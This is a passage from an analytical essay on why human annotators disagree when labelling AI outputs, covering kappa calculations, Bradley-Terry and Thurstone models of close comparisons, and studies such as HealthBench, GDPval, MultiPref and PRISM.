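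The usual explanation is that annotators use rating scales differently. One person may give a 3 where another gives a 4, even if both would put the items in the same order. Comparisons remove that source of disagreement, but they have much less advantage over yes-or-no labels with a clear rule, which involve no scale. The older finding, which measured comparisons against ratings, is therefore compatible with the observation that annotators agree less on preference comparisons than on well-defined classification.

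Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested the older finding again with professional translators. The same three translators judged each translation in three formats. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity, which gave the translation a score. In the second, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they simply said which of the two was better, and whether it was much better, or called them about the same. The researchers reduced all the results to "first better", "equal" or "second better" and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

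| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Simple choice between two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Errors marked, two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Song and colleagues conclude that seeing both translations improves agreement, but the only sizeable gain came when translators compared two translations and also had to mark specific errors. When they only chose between the translations, agreement improved by 0.02 in one language pair (220 segments) and by less than 0.01 in the other (104 segments).

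Their data suggests why that combination helps. If two translations contain the same mistake, an annotator should mark it in both. Translators did so for only 27% of shared errors when they saw one Chinese-to-English translation at a time, but for 68% when they saw both at once. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. When translations are judged separately, missing an error in one of them can reverse the apparent winner, and a side-by-side view prevents some of these misses. All the alphas are still low, probably in part because the researchers deliberately chose translation systems of similar quality.

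Despite these results, by 2023 the same annual evaluation was using the method in which annotators mark errors in one translation at a time. This method also records what is wrong with each translation, which a simple choice between translations cannot do, although Song and colleagues estimate that the choice costs about a third less.

### Expert graders with and without a fixed criterion

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of whether experts agree more on preferences than students or contractors do. This OpenAI benchmark gives AI models tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and mechanical engineering. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by models and some by human professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

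The experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the scoring gave half credit when one expert picked a winner and the other chose a tie. Under this scoring, chance agreement is at least 50%, so kappa would be at most (0.708 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.42. The annotators in OpenAI's summarisation project reached a kappa of 0.44 on texts that took far less time to read.

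In another part of the study, the researchers took work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a human professional's work and gave it to other experts for new ratings. In 23% of these ratings, the expert thought the model's work was better.

Experienced graders still have to weigh one merit against another. Patwardhan and colleagues note that graders considered structure, style, formatting and relevance as well as correctness. Two lawyers can agree on every strength and weakness of two memos and still disagree about which one they would send to a client.

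Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark, also had experts grade professional work, but against specific criteria. Each task has 71 criteria on average, and each criterion specifies a value, a tolerance or some other property that the work must have. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently marked one piece of work as passing or failing each criterion. They agreed 99.8% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996. The agreement formula is the same as GDPval's, but it gives no partial credit here because there are no ties.

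To focus on substantive requirements, the researchers had experts grade only the criteria with an importance weight of 3 or more out of 5. This may have excluded some formatting checks that experts would have disputed. The researchers also removed redundant passing checks from high-scoring tasks to keep a reasonable mix of passes and fails, but this has little effect on the result. About 70% of the remaining verdicts were passes, so chance agreement was 58%. If 90% had been passes, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same raw agreement would still have given a kappa of 0.99. Singh and colleagues attribute the near-unanimous agreement to the criteria, which specify things like computed values and required fields.

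The two benchmarks differ in both format and criterion, so we can't tell which one explains the gap between 71% and 99.8% agreement. Swapping the criteria would help. If experts judged which of two pieces of work satisfies more of the listed requirements, they would surely agree far more often than 71% of the time, unless the totals were close. If they gave a pass or fail on whether a piece of work is good enough to send to a client, their agreement would surely fall well short of 99.8%.

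Comparisons under a defined protocol can reach high agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs using four set criteria and four labels, two of them for ties. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. The extra labels raise kappa somewhat. Raw agreement works out at about 78%, which would give a kappa of 0.57 for a balanced choice between two labels, still well above GDPval's maximum of 0.42. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), kappa reached 0.85 for comparisons of how well captions fitted images, but many pairs differed greatly in quality.

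### Pass-or-fail verdicts that doctors dispute

In the opposite case, experts classify single items using written criteria, but agreement is low. HealthBench, an OpenAI dataset for evaluating medical chatbots, is a large example. Physicians read a chatbot's response and judged whether it met a given criterion, such as seeking missing context or referring an emergency properly. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one response judged against one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians.

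The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, and 77.0% of all verdicts were passes. Borgohain and Mariathas do not report a kappa for the physicians, but these figures are enough to estimate one:

raw agreement ≈ 1 − 0.225 = 0.775

chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646

kappa ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

This slightly understates agreement, because a case with four or five physicians counts as split even if only one dissents. About 22.0% of physician pairs disagreed, which gives 0.38. Kappa is therefore about 0.37.

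Doctors who applied HealthBench's written pass-or-fail criteria had higher raw agreement than the contractors who chose between summaries in OpenAI's summarisation project (77.5% against 72%), but lower kappa (0.37 against 0.44), which is the measure people usually quote. Other medical studies have found similar disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of a psychiatric diagnostic manual in which kappa for major depression was 0.28, and a study in which pathologists' agreement on breast biopsies was 75% overall but 48% for a borderline type of abnormality.

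### Where the doctors' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the sources of the disagreement by fitting a model that predicts each verdict from the identity of the physician and the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% specific to the case. The small figure for physicians means that few were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

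The 81.8% that the paper treats as noise in the physicians' judgment overstates how much they disagreed, because the model has no term for the quality of each response. If every physician fails a poor response and passes a good one, the difference between the two responses also counts toward the 81.8%. A kappa of 0.37 implies that two physicians who judge the same case share roughly 37% of the variance in verdicts. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of that, so agreed differences between responses should account for about 21. Subtracting those 21 points from the 81.8% gives a rough estimate that disagreement over particular cases makes up 61% of the variance, which is still by far the largest part.

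The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in the physicians' disagreement. Physicians disagreed more on criteria that called for a value judgment than on factual ones, but a model that included this distinction and the lengths of the criterion and the response explained just 1.2% of the variation.

That is only weak evidence against the idea that criteria drive agreement, because the criteria in HealthBench don't vary much in the relevant way. Three language models classified their wording and judged about 70% of them to be mainly evaluative, and disagreement stayed between 19% and 30% across the seven groups of criteria. The dataset offers little evidence of how well the same physicians would agree on whether a response gave the correct dose to within a stated tolerance.

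Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had already recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to disagreement, presumably because physicians can agree that a response handled a question well even when the question has no settled answer. If the conversation leaves out the patient's age or the severity of a symptom, physicians may disagree because they make different assumptions about it. Still, these categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

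Disagreement also peaked on responses of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of verdicts that were passes. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases when that share was above 94%, and on 38.5% when it was below 50%. Their fitted curve shows disagreement falling again for clearly bad responses.

Part of that peak arises because quality was measured from the same votes as disagreement. Two physicians who split produce a pass rate of 50% by definition, which places their disagreement in the middle of the scale. When the researchers left a case's own verdicts out of the quality measure, quality explained 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%. The peak remained, so borderline responses do seem to divide physicians more, though by less than the raw curve suggests.

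Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. It could come from stable differences in how physicians read particular cases, or from inconsistency in each physician's own judgments. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because no physician judged the same case twice.

### How much the format explains

In the three studies where the same people judged the same quality both ways, switching from separate judgments to direct comparisons raised kappa or alpha by 0.01 to 0.07. Röttger and colleagues raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 by giving annotators detailed guidelines, without changing the yes-or-no format. The studies are too different for an exact ratio, but the gain from guidelines was roughly ten times as large or more. Annotators usually agree less on preference comparisons than on well-defined classification because the question is more open, and asking them to rate each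 response for overall quality would leave it just as open.

HealthBench shows that annotators need more than a written criterion to agree. They must also be able to answer the question from the material they are given, without supplying their own facts or priorities. The MKA criteria differ most from HealthBench's medical criteria in this respect.

The format still affects which items are hard. Responses are hard to classify when they are close to the threshold, and hard to compare when they are close to each other in quality. Two excellent responses are easy to classify, since both pass, but can be very difficult to compare. Two mediocre responses may both be borderline passes even though one is plainly better. A team that samples both responses from the same model will collect many close pairs, regardless of its guidelines.

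## Why close comparisons produce low kappa

Annotators disagree more when two responses are closer in quality, and this lowers kappa faster than most people expect. A short calculation shows that even careful annotators with good instructions can have a kappa near 0.4 simply because the pairs they received were close in quality.

### From choice probability to kappa

Take a single pair of responses. Its choice probability, p, is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response. Now draw two annotators who judge the pair independently. Both pick the first response with probability p × p, and both pick the second with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so:

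probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If three-quarters of the pool favour the same response (p = 0.75), two people drawn at random from that pool agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625).

Raw agreement for a whole dataset is the average of this quantity over all its pairs. If annotators cannot declare ties and a coin flip decides which response counts as the first, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Combining the two formulas gives:

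kappa = average over pairs of (2p − 1)²

The term 2p − 1 is the margin by which the pool prefers one response to the other, and kappa is the square of that margin. At p = 0.75, the margin is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.25. Squaring barely changes a margin near 1, but it reduces a margin of 0.10 to 0.01.

| Choice probability | Raw agreement | Kappa | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
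| 0.60 | 52% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 82% | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.96 | 4.6 |

A kappa of 0.60 requires a choice probability of about 0.89 on every pair (roughly eight in nine annotators preferring the same response). A pair on which 60% of people prefer one response adds almost nothing to kappa, even though the preference is real and a large enough survey would detect it.

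### What sets the choice probability

The quality gaps in the table are differences in score under the Bradley-Terry formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^−gap). A gap of 1 gives a kappa of 0.21, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.06. For small gaps, kappa is roughly the gap squared divided by four, so halving the gap cuts kappa to about a quarter of its value.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, state this formula's assumptions about annotators. Each response has a true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution), the share of annotators who pick the first response equals the Bradley-Terry probability. A wide gap between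 the true scores produces agreement because few annotators have biases that differ enough to reverse it.

An older model reaches nearly the same curve from a different starting point. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began with the fact that one person, shown the same two handwriting samples on different days, does not always choose the same one. He concluded that the quality a person perceives in a sample fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. In his simplest case, both samples fluctuate independently, by the same amount and according to a normal distribution:

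gap = 1.414 × z

Here z is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution falls, and gaps are measured in standard deviations of one sample's perceived quality. A choice probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations, and 0.90 to a gap of 1.81.

In Thurstone's account, the same observer can judge a pair differently at different times, while Sun and colleagues describe annotators who never change their minds but differ from each other. Kappa depends only on p, so it is the same in both cases, and distinguishing them requires showing annotators the same pair twice.

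Thurstone's version shows more clearly that a comparison is close when the quality gap is small relative to how much people's impressions vary. Suppose the gap stays at 1.81 but the standard deviation of perceived quality doubles, perhaps because the instructions no longer say whether accuracy or tone matters more. The choice probability drops from 0.90 to 0.74 and kappa from 0.64 to 0.23. The Bradley-Terry model has no separate term for this variation, so its estimate of the gap would shrink instead. Unclear instructions therefore lower kappa in the same way as similar responses.

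### A dataset with mixed pairs

Real datasets contain both easy and hard pairs. Suppose that one response is clearly better in 40% of pairs, somewhat better in another 40%, and no better than the other in the remaining 20%:

| Type of pair | Share of pairs | Choice probability | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40% | 0.95 | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| Fairly close | 40% | 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
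| Toss-up | 20% | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| All pairs | 100% | | 71% | 0.42 |

Overall kappa is 0.40 × 0.81 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.42, and about three-quarters of it comes from the clear pairs. This is close to the kappa of 0.44 (72% agreement) from OpenAI's summarisation project, even though the annotators in the example are careful and understand the task. The mix of pairs also limits how often even a perfect reward model could match one annotator's labels.

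The calculation does not work in reverse, because different datasets can produce the same kappa. A kappa of 0.42 would also result if every pair had a choice probability of 0.83, or if annotators were unanimous on 42% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. These datasets would need different remedies.

Kappa also changes when a team changes the mix of comparisons, even if the annotators' judgments stay the same. In the example, removing the toss-ups raises kappa to 0.53. Removing the clear pairs instead, perhaps to avoid paying for obvious labels, lowers it to 0.17.

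### The same formula for classification

The formula for comparisons is a special case of one that covers any two-label task. For single-item classification, let p be the probability that a random annotator gives an item the first label, and let P be the average of p over all items. Then:

kappa = variance of p across items / (P × (1 − P))

The denominator is the total variance of the labels, with one label coded as 1 and the other as 0. Kappa is the share of that variance that comes from differences between items. When the sides are randomized, P is 0.50 and the denominator is 0.25, so kappa is again the average of (2p − 1)².

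This formula describes a population of items and annotators, whereas most textbooks define kappa as a calculation on a table of counts. Kraemer argued for a population definition in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*. This definition shows that kappa describes the items as well as the people who label them. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, call this property reliability, the ability of a test to tell patients apart. In their hypothetical example, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, so about 45% of the variation in the labels reflects differences between the patients, though they caution that this reading treats a yes-or-no label as a continuous measurement.

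Now apply the formula to a well-defined classification task, such as checking comments against a specific rule. Suppose that 90% of the comments are clear, half of them violations and half not, so p is 0.98 or 0.02. The other 10% are borderline, with p at 0.50. Because the two labels are equally common, the shorter formula applies:

kappa = 0.90 × 0.96² + 0.10 × 0 = 0.83

Raw agreement is 91.5%. To reach the same kappa, a preference dataset would need about 96% of annotators to favour the same response on every pair, which corresponds to a quality gap of about 3.

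Classification does better here only because more of its items are clear. If half the comments were borderline, kappa would be 0.46, close to the mixed preference set's. HealthBench is a real dataset of this kind, and its physicians disagreed most often on middling responses. The kappa paradox also applies. If only 10% of the clear comments were violations, raw agreement would still be 91.5%, but kappa would drop to 0.67.

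In classification, annotators can also disagree because some are stricter than others. One of Vanbelle and colleagues' obstetricians calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the other four call 30% to 45% abnormal. Without this obstetrician, kappa is 0.75. Comparisons with random sides lack this source of disagreement, because annotators can't be strict or lenient towards "response 1". Differences in strictness are therefore an unlikely cause of low kappa in comparisons.

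As in the hate-speech experiment, the instructions can make the same items easy or hard to judge. *Rating experiments in forestry* (Pommerening, Pallarés Ramos and colleagues, 2018) analysed 36 exercises in British forests, in which groups of 9 to 20 people, nearly all from the state forestry services, marked trees for felling. Agreement was low overall, but it was much higher when the task was to remove mainly small trees than when it was to remove the direct competitors of the best trees. Small trees are easy to recognise, but foresters can reasonably disagree about which large tree is holding back a better one.

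In all these formulas, p is a probability for the whole pool of annotators, and vote shares from only two or three of them estimate it poorly. Suppose every pair is a toss-up and two annotators judge each one. Half the pairs will get a unanimous vote by chance, and using the vote shares as p would give a kappa of 0.50 when the true value is zero. Fleiss' kappa avoids this error because it counts agreements between separate votes on the same item.

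### Why RLHF datasets contain so many close pairs

In most RLHF projects, both responses come from the same model or from two versions of it. They reflect the same training data, style and gaps in knowledge, so they often make the same points and mistakes. Lambert shows two answers that a user received side by side from different test versions of ChatGPT, and calls them "very close" and a reminder that preference data is noisy.

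Sun and colleagues examined how close such pairs usually are. They generated ten responses to each prompt with small open models and scored them with an existing reward model. They compared three ways of forming a pair: two random responses, the two in the middle of the ranking, and the best with the worst. The average score gap between random responses was similar to the gap between the middle two, so they concluded that ordinary sampling probably yields pairs of very similar responses.

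"Similar" is probably a loose description. If the scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, two random responses would differ on average by about 4.6 times as much as the middle two of ten. But the best and worst of the ten would differ by 2.7 times as much as two random responses, so random pairs are still far closer than they could be. A reward model produced the scores, so the study does not show how close people would have found the responses.

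The Bradley-Terry model relates kappa to the variety in a language model's responses. Suppose the scores of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and annotators compare two responses chosen at random. A standard deviation of 1.6 gives a kappa of 0.44, the same as in the summarisation project. Halving the standard deviation to 0.8 lowers kappa to 0.21.

Better models are likely to narrow the range of quality among responses. A weak model sometimes gives a good answer and sometimes misreads the question, and those two responses are easy to compare. A stronger model seldom misreads the question, so annotators more often choose between two competent answers. Kappa falls because the range is narrower, not because the responses are better. If every response improved by the same amount, the gaps between them and kappa would stay the same. Harder prompts, on which even a strong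 model sometimes fails, can widen the range again.

A team could avoid close pairs by choosing responses that are far apart, but a reward model learns little about the size of a very wide gap. If 99% of people prefer one response, the gap is 4.6, and if 99.9% do, it is 6.9. Twenty annotators would probably be unanimous in both cases. Thurstone similarly warned that proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 do not measure a gap equally reliably. Sun and colleagues show mathematically that estimates of the gap become unstable when p approaches 0 or 1, and recommend comparing responses that are fairly close.

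Their experiments show that pairs can also be too close in quality. Reward models trained on the two middle-ranked responses often failed to pick out better answers. They performed substantially better when the training pairs combined responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. This change helped much less when the original pairs were already the best and worst responses. The annotators were simulated and made more errors on closer pairs, so the results do not show whether people can sensibly compare responses to different prompts, such as an answer about tax law and a poem.

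### An experiment with wide and narrow gaps

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports an experiment in which people made a comparison of this kind. Eight participants completed three tasks of ten items each. In the first, they rated how well a caption matched its image, from 1 to 5. In the second, they saw two different images, each with a caption, and chose the better match. In the third, they chose between two captions for the same image. The researchers measured the gap between captions using average ratings from an existing dataset. They also converted each participant's ratings into choices, dropping ties.

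| Task | Average gap in rating | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two captioned images | 2.57 | 95% | 0.85 |
| Choice between two captions for one image | 1.16 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Choices derived from ratings | 1.39 | 85% | 0.69 |

The two direct comparisons fit the prediction, since kappa was 0.85 where the gaps were wide and 0.78 where they were narrow. (These gaps are in points on a five-point scale, so they cannot be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula.) But this difference in kappa is very weak evidence. In the task with wide gaps, only two of 80 votes went against the majority, and both came from the same participant. Without that person, kappa would have been 1.00. In the task with narrow gaps, four participants each cast one dissenting vote. Two of those votes were on very close pairs, but one was on the pair with the widest gap of the ten.

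The ratings task used different items, so its lower kappa does not show that ratings are a worse format. The 1.39 is the average over all 45 possible pairs of the ten rated captions, and 13 of those pairs differ by half a point or less. Only one of the ten same-image pairs was that close. Ties were dropped separately for each participant, which removed some of the closest pairs but left sets that are hard to compare with the other two tasks.

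### When closeness is the wrong explanation

The choice probability can be near 0.50 even when two responses are not close, because annotators may have opposing preferences. Suppose half the annotators always prefer concise answers and the other half always prefer detailed ones. On a pair that differs only in length, p is 0.50 and kappa is zero, yet nobody finds the choice difficult. The Bradley-Terry model would assign the two responses equal scores, as though the difference between them did not matter.

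The formula for kappa still holds for two annotators drawn at random from this pool, but it doesn't show that two people who share a taste always agree (a kappa of 1) and two with opposite tastes always disagree (a kappa of −1). An uneven split is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary close pair. If 70% of annotators prefer the detailed answer, kappa is 0.16 and the model's estimated gap is 0.85.

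When Thurstone extended his method from one observer to a group, he thought it safe to assume normally distributed impressions unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Differing tastes in length, tone or political content can easily split annotators in this way.

The model also fails when annotators make the same mistake. Kappa depends on the square of 2p − 1, so it is 0.64 whether 90% of annotators choose the better response or 90% choose the worse one. Sun and colleagues assume the second case doesn't happen. In their model of labelling errors, the chance of choosing the better response is 50% for very close pairs and rises as the gap widens. With the fluent but wrong answers described earlier, that chance can fall well below 50%.

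Training annotators to be more accurate can lower kappa. Suppose that on some pairs, 90% of annotators choose a fluent but wrong answer, and training raises the share who choose the correct one from 10% to 50%. Raw agreement then falls from 82% to 50%, and kappa falls from 0.64 to zero. If further training raises the correct share to 90%, kappa returns to 0.64.

Annotators may also not judge independently. If two annotators discuss a pair or consult the same chatbot, they will agree more often than p² + (1 − p)², even when the two responses are equally good. This raises their kappa, so the responses in each pair will seem further apart in quality than they are.

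## Finding out why annotators disagree

Kappa doesn't show whether annotators are wavering or firmly disagree with each other, and the two problems need different remedies. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists four reasons annotators who do their best still differ: the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people genuinely disagree, or several answers are right.

In preference comparisons, it helps to separate six sources of disagreement from mere closeness in quality:

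- differing taste, as when one annotator likes short answers and another likes long ones;
- an unclear prompt, which each response reads in a different but reasonable way;
- differing weights on criteria, as when both annotators think A is more accurate and B is kinder, but disagree about which matters more;
- missed errors, as when only one annotator notices a wrong dose;
- inattention, as when an annotator clicks without reading;
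- no stable preference, as when an annotator reads both responses, has no view, and picks one because the form requires it.

### What disputed pairs have in common

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, the ratings dataset described earlier, three to five annotators scored each response in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers derived preferences from these scores, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

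A pair counted as "diverging" if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2.

The 39% and 24% depend on how many people judged each pair, because each extra annotator adds another chance of disagreement. In the mixed dataset from the previous section, two annotators would disagree on 29% of pairs, but a group of four would have at least one disagreement on 52%. Weighted kappa does not have this problem, and it was also lower for MultiPref (0.27 against 0.39).

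The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity or technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
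| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including made-up facts | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because the disagreement on one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements.

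The table is better evidence of possible causes of disagreement than of actual ones. The researchers inferred causes by reading the responses and did not code a matching sample of pairs on which annotators agreed. Most pairs of chatbot answers differ in length, so verbosity might look like a plausible cause of disagreement in many of those pairs too. The percentages also come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, and the three coders agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

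MultiPref would allow a more direct test of whether annotators differ in taste, because each of them labelled about 225 pairs. If some annotators prefer longer responses, those who chose the longer response more often in one half of their pairs should do the same in the other half.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained some on the majority label and others on every annotator's label.

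One of these models was trained to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs with an agreed winner and 0.86 on agreed ties. On pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, closer to that for an agreed winner than for a tie. Some gap is reasonable, since a three-to-one vote still has a winner, but the size of the gap gave little indication that annotators disagreed.

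The researchers also checked whether a small gap could at least flag the strongly disputed pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a random strongly disputed pair ranks as more disputed than a random pair from the rest. The ordinary reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's label did not help. This is probably partly because pairs that annotators agreed were ties have even smaller gaps than disputed pairs.

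Reward models that predict a spread of opinion did better, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.65. One version outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and another predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5. On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance version picked the preferred response as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%), so predicting the variance did not reduce accuracy there. It was still a weak detector on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.62.

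A language model acting as judge was no better at detecting disagreement. It picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of those where annotators agreed. To find out which pairs are contested, a team therefore needs several people to label each one.

### Self-consistency

Even several labels per pair do not show whether the annotators hold firm views. Self-consistency, which is how often one person gives the same answer to a repeated pair, does. Its relation to agreement between people is simple if each annotator has their own probability of choosing the first response on any given occasion:

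self-consistency − agreement between annotators = 2 × variance of those probabilities across annotators

Three pools can all have a choice probability of 0.75 and still differ completely in self-consistency:

| Pool | Agreement between annotators | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the first response 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 81% of people pick it 90% of the time, the others 10% of the time | 62.5% | 82% |
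| 75% of people always pick it, the others never do | 62.5% | 100% |

If the two figures are about equal, the annotators are interchangeable, and they disagree because each of them sometimes changes their own answers. A large difference means that the disagreement comes from differences in how the annotators judge.

Few projects have published results from having people repeat real preference comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before on 51 of 75 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

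These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so nobody was better placed to know what they wanted. But the sample is small, so the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 78%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Some of the changes may also have been from a preference to "about the same", which is milder than a reversal.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, had annotators rate how similar two responses were, from 1 to 5. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. But the correlation between different annotators' ratings of overall similarity was only 0.47. Allowing a one-point change is generous on a five-point scale, but the disagreement seems to come more from annotators having different standards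 than from individuals being inconsistent.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF teams should check whether an annotation reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four types:

- a non-attitude, where the person has no preference but answers anyway;
- a constructed preference, which the person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so that a different wording or occasion may produce a different answer;
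- a measurement artifact, where the answer reflects confusion or a careless reading;
- a genuine preference, which may still be somewhat unsettled.

Their evidence comes from two datasets that contain scores, not comparisons. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a scale up to 100, and a few scored the same response more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases by hand:

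| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

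The 57% is a share of conflicts, not of annotations, because the researchers selected these cases for their conflicting scores. They do not report how many identical repeats matched, so the study gives no rate of self-consistency. They also found conflicting scores in 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%), but this isn't a self-consistency rate either, because only 65 of the 136 involved the same response, and different responses sometimes deserve different scores.

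Small talk also accounts for much of the high share of non-attitudes. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and the researchers classified all of them as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about such content. Of the other 26 cases, 7 were non-attitudes. Non-attitudes would probably be less common in a preference project that pays for comparisons of substantive answers.

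In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

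However, the average score across all annotators was 15 points higher for the first reactor prompt, so many of them may have seen a real difference between the two requests. A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software is stronger evidence of instability, because the average scores were nearly identical (48 and 49) but 22% of annotators scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

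### The harm verdicts that flip

The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random selections of the same person's scores. They did not use repeated or reworded items for this result.

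The variance of an annotator's scores within a theme is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. An annotator who gives a harmless question about privacy 5 and a dangerous one 95 has a high variance, but may be judging carefully. Someone who scores nearly everything in the theme at 90 looks very consistent. That could explain why the "consistent" half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that inconsistent annotators are more permissive.

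They counted flips by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and comparing the majority verdict with the full pool's. Verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 of the dataset's 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators flips about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half would also flip some, but the paper doesn't report how many.

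### Objections to the instability argument

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that the inconsistencies are just inattention, which better screening would remove. They reply that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and content of the prompt, and persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear items. This reply is fair for the software prompts. It is less convincing for the greeting that got 10, 50 and 100, because a person who thinks an item is trivial has little reason to attend to it.

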